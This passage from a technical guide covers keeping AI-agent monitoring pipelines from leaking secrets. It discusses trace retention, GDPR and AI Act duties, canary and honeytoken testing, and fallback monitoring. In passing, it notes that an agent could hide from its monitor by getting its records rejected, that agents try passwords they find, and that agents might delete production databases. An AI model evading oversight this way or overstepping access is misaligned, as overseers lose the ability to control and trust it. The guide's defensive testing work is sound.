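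Keeping records for a shorter time helps less if the thief stays, because new records keep arriving. Someone with access for 60 days can copy 90 days' worth of records from the 30-day store and 425 days' worth from the one-year store. The 30-day store then loses about a fifth as much as the one-year store, compared with a twelfth if the thief copies the records only once.

LangSmith keeps ordinary traces for 14 days and some others for 400, according to both tianpan.co and LangChain's documentation. tianpan.co also claims that customers of the hosted version can't change these periods. But LangChain lets customers with the right permissions choose between the two for each project, and Enterprise customers can set the longer one themselves, up to 400 days.

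According to LangChain's *Why are my traces being automatically upgraded to extended retention?*, LangSmith by default extends a trace's retention from 14 days to 400 when a person or program adds feedback, an automation rule matches the trace, or someone puts it in a review queue. So if an AI grader recorded its score as feedback on every trace, LangSmith would keep all of them for 400 days, about 29 times as long as a company using LangSmith might expect.

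If a grader gave feedback on only 5% of traces, the store would hold an average of 0.95 × 14 + 0.05 × 400 = 33.3 days' worth of records instead of 14, and the flagged traces would make up 60% of them. Those are also the traces most likely to contain something sensitive.

In other products, viewing a trace can extend how long it is kept. Datadog's *Data Retention Periods* lists 15 or 30 days for indexed spans, the individual steps of a trace, but says the company keeps viewed traces for as long as the customer has an account. Splunk keeps raw traces for 8 days and viewed "traces of interest" for up to 13 months. A reviewer who opens an alert about an exposed password in one of these products may therefore extend how long the password is stored.

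Copies can also outlast the original. LangChain's *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?* says that deletion is permanent, but LangChain's *Usage and billing* says that datasets have no time limit, so a team that saves suspicious traces in a dataset as test cases keeps their text indefinitely. Langfuse is a similar tool that customers can run on their own servers. Its *Data retention* page warns these customers that if their storage service keeps old versions of files, Langfuse's deletions do not remove those versions, and the customer has to delete them separately.

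tianpan.co describes a related mistake. A company negotiates zero data retention with its model provider, then sends the same prompts to a tracing vendor that keeps them for up to 400 days.

Very short retention can destroy evidence. NordLayer's engineer exposed the same file over three weeks, so a 14-day store would have deleted the first sessions before the last one took place. A company could keep full transcripts for 30 days and the reduced, four-field records for a year. It could keep a flagged session longer when a named person decides an investigation needs it.

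### Legal duties in both directions

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to transcripts that contain information about identifiable people, including the developers. Under Article 5, an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose and may keep it in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires. The GDPR does not set a number of days, so the organisation has to be able to justify how long it keeps the data. The chance that transcripts might be useful one day is a poor justification for keeping all of them for a year.

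The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets a minimum retention period for logs from high-risk systems, such as those that companies use for hiring or banks use to assess credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the organisation using the system. Other laws, especially data protection law, can override both minimums.

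These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The GDPR already applies, so a company can't use the AI Act's future minimum retention period to justify keeping personal data now.

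A company could probably comply with both laws by keeping event records for six months and deleting transcripts after 30 days. Article 12 covers events that help people identify risks and follow how the system operates, and for most systems it does not require a full copy of every prompt and reply. Some systems may need to keep more content so that people can understand the recorded events.

Most coding agents will not count as high-risk, but their monitor might if an employer used it to judge staff, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A company that only wants to catch misbehaving agents therefore has a good reason to keep the monitor's scores out of performance reviews.

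### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can override a retention period. In the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a US magistrate judge ordered the company on 13 May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. These included chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. OpenAI objected, but the district judge left the order in place in June.

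On 9 October 2025 the magistrate judge approved a settlement of the preservation dispute, which released OpenAI from its general duty to save new logs after 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, and to go on saving new ones from certain accounts that the news organisations had identified. The general duty had lasted 136 days, so by the end OpenAI could have been holding about 166 days' worth of deleted chats instead of the usual 30.

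The newspapers still had access to logs after the order ended. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* mentions that the court separately compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats, after the company had removed identifying details.

The preservation order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers who used OpenAI's models under zero data retention, for whom OpenAI had no stored logs to preserve. A company that keeps its agents' transcripts could face a similar order, so its system should be able to preserve one customer's or one month's records while still deleting the rest.

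## Testing the monitoring path for leaks

A software update can undo any of the measures a company takes to prevent leaks, such as choosing its fields carefully, redacting the rest and deleting everything after 30 days. The company can check whether these measures still work by planting canary values, which are fake secrets used only to show where they turn up. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue that the US standards agency last updated in August 2025, calls this technique tainting. Its simplest example is a false email address in a customer database. If mail arrives at that address, somebody outside has a copy of the database.

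To test a monitoring system, the company searches for the canaries itself instead of waiting for a thief to use one. It should run the test before launch and after every change to the agent, the monitor, the filters or a vendor's settings. A monthly run would also catch changes that a vendor didn't announce.

### Planting the canaries

Each canary should appear in only one place, so that a copy in a Slack channel shows where the leak began.

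| Place | Example | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| File | A .env file with the password harbour-violet-19 | The monitor exports file contents |
| Prompt | "Our client Orrin Tellwick is selling his firm" | A summary repeats the user's request |
| Tool result | A customer record with an invented phone number | Traces include tool output |
| Request header | A fake API key | A log includes the whole request |
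| Error message | A database address containing a password | A crash report copies the program's input |
| Image | A screenshot of an invented account number | The filter reads only text |

Request headers are easy to forget when testing for leaks. The UK Home Office's *Securing application logging* (2023) warns that some software logs entire requests and responses, including login tokens and personal data. A canary in the Authorization header could have exposed LiteLLM's guardrail bug if the test had included a guardrail that returned the full request.

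Canaries in familiar formats make a filter look better than it is. If every canary looks like a GitHub token, a filter with a rule for GitHub tokens will remove them all, and the company won't learn whether it catches passwords that staff made up. Random strings have a similar weakness. *ContextLeak* (2025), which tests leaks from examples placed in a model's prompt, uses a canary of 64 random hexadecimal digits. A randomness test with a threshold of 3.5 bits per character would catch such a string but miss orders2026, the password in the earlier MySQL command.

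Language models may also avoid repeating strings that are obviously secret. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) planted unique markers, realistic fake identifiers and facts in ordinary language. Of the leaks they classified, 18 were exact copies of markers, 24 were identifiers in known formats and 184 were paraphrases, such as saying that a patient was being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnostic code.

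The canaries should therefore resemble the company's own secrets, with each kind in roughly its real proportion. If the filter matches text against entries in the password manager, only some of the canaries should be stored there.

No canary should give access to any real system, but one can be a honeytoken, a fake login that raises an alarm when somebody tries it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on secure software, recommends honeytokens because normal work never touches them, so there are almost no false alarms (the advice is reproduced on myctrl.tools). Coding agents may cause more false alarms because they sometimes try whatever password they find. The alarm should record which machine used the login.

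### Running the sessions and searching

The test needs the same settings as the live system but no real customer data. NIST recommends dummy data for tests like this because live data in a test environment creates its own risk.

1. Write down where each canary may properly appear. The company's own transcript store may be allowed to hold the .env password, while the Slack channel is not.
2. Search every destination for the canaries before planting them, to rule out chance matches. Then put a separate control value directly into each destination and confirm that the search finds it.
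3. Run ordinary sessions that use each canary. OWASP's *CRV2 LoggingCode*, an archived guide to reviewing code, advises keeping logging on during security tests. Logging that the testers switched off can't leak during the test.
4. Have the agent attempt forbidden actions, such as creating a public repository. Without these, the monitor may never write an alert or an explanation that could quote a secret.
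5. Cause failures. Refuse a database connection, kill the agent in the middle of a tool call, and stop the redaction filter while records are arriving.
6. Wait for slow jobs to finish. Watcher's Deep Review starts only after an hour without activity, and many companies make backups overnight.
7. Search every destination in the data-flow inventory, including alerts, summaries, error logs, vendor consoles and a restored backup.

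An agent's clean final reply is poor evidence that its logs are clean. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran 100 scenarios on each of five models. For every model, they found protected data in the logs of more than 60% of scenarios, although almost none of it reached the final output. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, so current rates may differ.

The search has to cover more than exact copies. According to *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), agents' messages, visible reasoning and execution logs often paraphrase a protected value, while tool-call arguments hold it in a separate field. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) found that leaks outside an agent's memory were frequent but often partial. The company should look for fragments and encoded versions of each canary, and use text recognition on images.

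Finding paraphrased leaks requires a person or a model. On 1,000 labelled passages, El Yagoubi and colleagues' search for exact markers found 8% of leaks. Adding patterns raised this to 18%, and adding a language model as a judge raised it to 93%. The full method also flagged 4.8% of harmless passages, so a person has to check its findings. An exact search would find a larger share of leaks in a log that copies tool output word for word, but it may miss most of those in summaries and graders' explanations.

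A company can't search every destination. It can't look through OpenAI's stored prompts, for example, but it can record and search the requests its own server sends to OpenAI. If a request contains a canary, the test should count OpenAI as having received the canary.

### Testing fields, connections and deletion

Three further tests check the system's structure and don't depend on guessing which secrets might leak.

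The first test checks that the exporter rejects any record with an unapproved field or value. A tester sends it one valid record and several bad ones: one with an extra field called `prompt_text`, one with a sentence where the tool's name belongs, and one with an exact duration instead of a band. The exporter should accept only the valid record. OWASP's *Implement Security Logging and Monitoring* recommends a single central routine for all logging, which is a good place for this check because every record passes through it. The rejection notice must not quote the bad record, or the notice itself will leak the data. The exporter should also report how many records it rejects, since an agent that could add a bad field to its records could otherwise hide from the monitor by having them rejected.

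The network test compares the monitor's actual connections with its declared destinations. *V16*, the logging chapter in version 5.0 of OWASP's security verification standard, requires an inventory of an application's logs and allows logs to be sent only to places listed there. A firewall outside the monitor can record each connection during the canary sessions, including during failures, when an error reporter may contact a new address. The monitor fails the test if it connects to an undeclared destination. A declared destination that it never contacted also needs attention, because the test probably didn't exercise that route. The test can't show what the monitor sent to a declared destination, so the company also needs the canaries.

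To test deletion, an administrator deletes one session through the normal procedure and searches every destination for its canaries. The tester should repeat the search after the vendor's promised deletion time and again after the oldest backup should have expired. Anything that remains should match an exception the company has already accepted, such as a score without text. Deletion has failed if an old alert still quotes the password, even if the transcript is gone.

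### What a clean result means

Suppose the company runs 300 independent trials and finds no leaks. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

so the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, at least one leak would have appeared in more than 95% of such tests. But at 1%, a system that handles 50,000 sensitive values a month would still leak 500 of them. A useful shortcut is that the bound is about 3 divided by the number of clean trials. To get it down to 5 leaks a month, the company would need about 30,000 clean trials.

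The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred canaries in one prompt count as one trial, because a single setting can expose or protect them all. If the 300 trials consist of 30 situations, each repeated ten times, and the repeats always give the same result, the bound is 9.5%. The bound is also weaker for each part of the system than for the whole. With 50 trials in each of the six places in the table, a clean result for images alone gives a bound of 5.8%.

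The calculation assumes that the search finds every leak. If the real leaks were mostly paraphrases and an exact search found only 8% of them, as in *AgentLeak*, the bound would rise from 1% to about 12%.

Canaries also can't show whether harmless-looking metadata identifies somebody. NIST describes a motivated intruder test for this, in which a person with a specified amount of time, skill and inside knowledge tries to identify people in the released data. A colleague could try to name the developers behind a week of reduced records. NIST cautions that this test alone "cannot prove" that the protection is sufficient.

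### Measuring detection and leakage together

A monitor that receives nothing will pass every leak test, so the company has to measure detection at the same time. It can record one set of harmful and harmless sessions containing canaries, then test each version of the monitor on those recordings. Live sessions would make the comparison less reliable because the agent may act differently each time.

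El Yagoubi and colleagues report both leaks and task completion for one defence, which masks data that the task doesn't require. In 120 scenarios, it reduced leaks between agents and into shared memory from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. They didn't measure whether a monitor could still catch misbehaving agents, which a monitoring team would need to measure alongside leaks.

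The numbers in this table are invented. They describe 200 harmful and 2,000 harmless sessions containing 1,000 sensitive values.

| Data sent to the monitor | Harms missed (of 200) | False alarms (of 2,000) | Sensitive values exported (of 1,000) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full transcript | 16 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Redacted transcript, every secret replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 31 | 26 | 60 |
| Redacted transcript, a consistent label for each secret | 20 | 24 | 60 |
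| Staged review of the labelled transcript | 24 | 18 | 22 |
| Four metadata fields | 90 | 50 | 0 |

The company can drop "[REDACTED]" at once, because consistent labels export the same number of values and let the monitor catch more harms with fewer false alarms. It should then apply any fixed limits, such as a contract that forbids sending patient data to outside companies. Under that contract, an outside monitor could receive only the four metadata fields.

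To choose between sending the whole labelled transcript and staged review, the company should scale the results to its own volumes. Suppose that each month its agents handle 50,000 sensitive values and run 5 harmful sessions. Compared with sending the whole transcript, staged review would miss one more harmful session every ten months and export 1,900 fewer values every month. A company that mainly fears losing customer data would probably choose staged review. A company whose agents can delete the production database might prefer the labelled transcript, or use staged review and add a local rule that blocks the deletion.

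The difference of four missed harms may also be due to chance. Suppose the monitor with the labelled transcript caught seven harms that staged review missed, and missed three that staged review caught. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. The company should test more harmful sessions before paying much for that difference. It should also list the misses by type, because a total of 24 misses could include every theft in the test.

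### When a canary appears

A canary in the wrong place means real secrets may have taken the same path. NIST calls this an information spill and advises alerting the responsible staff through a channel not involved in the spill. If the canary turned up in a Slack alert, the team should not post the details in that Slack channel.

The team should first stop the export at the collector or firewall, including automatic retries, which could send the same records again. It should then save the evidence before routine deletion removes it: the record with the canary, the software versions and settings, and the logs of who opened the destination. The canary record is fairly safe to keep because its secret is fake. For records with real data, the team can usually keep only the time, location and record number. It can put the few records it needs in full into an encrypted store that very few people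 can read.

Next, before searching for copies, it should revoke every real credential that could have taken the same path since the last clean test. A revoked password is useless wherever it ended up. Revoking them first also makes the search safer, since typing a live password into a vendor's search box could put it in the vendor's search log.

The team can then use the inventory to search every destination downstream of the leaking component, delete the copies, and ask outside companies to confirm that they have deleted theirs. If personal data leaked, revocation can't help, and NIST's guidance calls for assessing the harm and deciding whether to notify the people affected. After the repair, the team should repeat the whole test with new canaries, because the old ones may still be in a backup and cause false matches.

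### Monitoring while the export is stopped

Stopping the export could leave the agents working with nobody watching. NIST allows for a backup logging system that does only part of the main system's job, and for running with reduced functions when logging fails. For AI agents, the backup could have three parts:

- Rules on each machine continue to block forbidden tools and unapproved destinations.
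- A separate program sends the four metadata fields to a server inside the company, by a route that doesn't pass through the leaking component.
- A person approves any action that changes the live system or sends data outside.

The full records can stay encrypted on the developers' machines until the filter is repaired. They must pass through the repaired filter before the monitor reviews them, or the leak will happen again. If the backup fails too, the company should pause any agents that can do serious damage.

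The company needs to run a separate canary test on the backup route before an emergency. It should also replay the harmful sessions through that route. With the invented figures above, monitoring only four metadata fields would miss 90 of 200 harms. That might be acceptable for an afternoon but not for a month.
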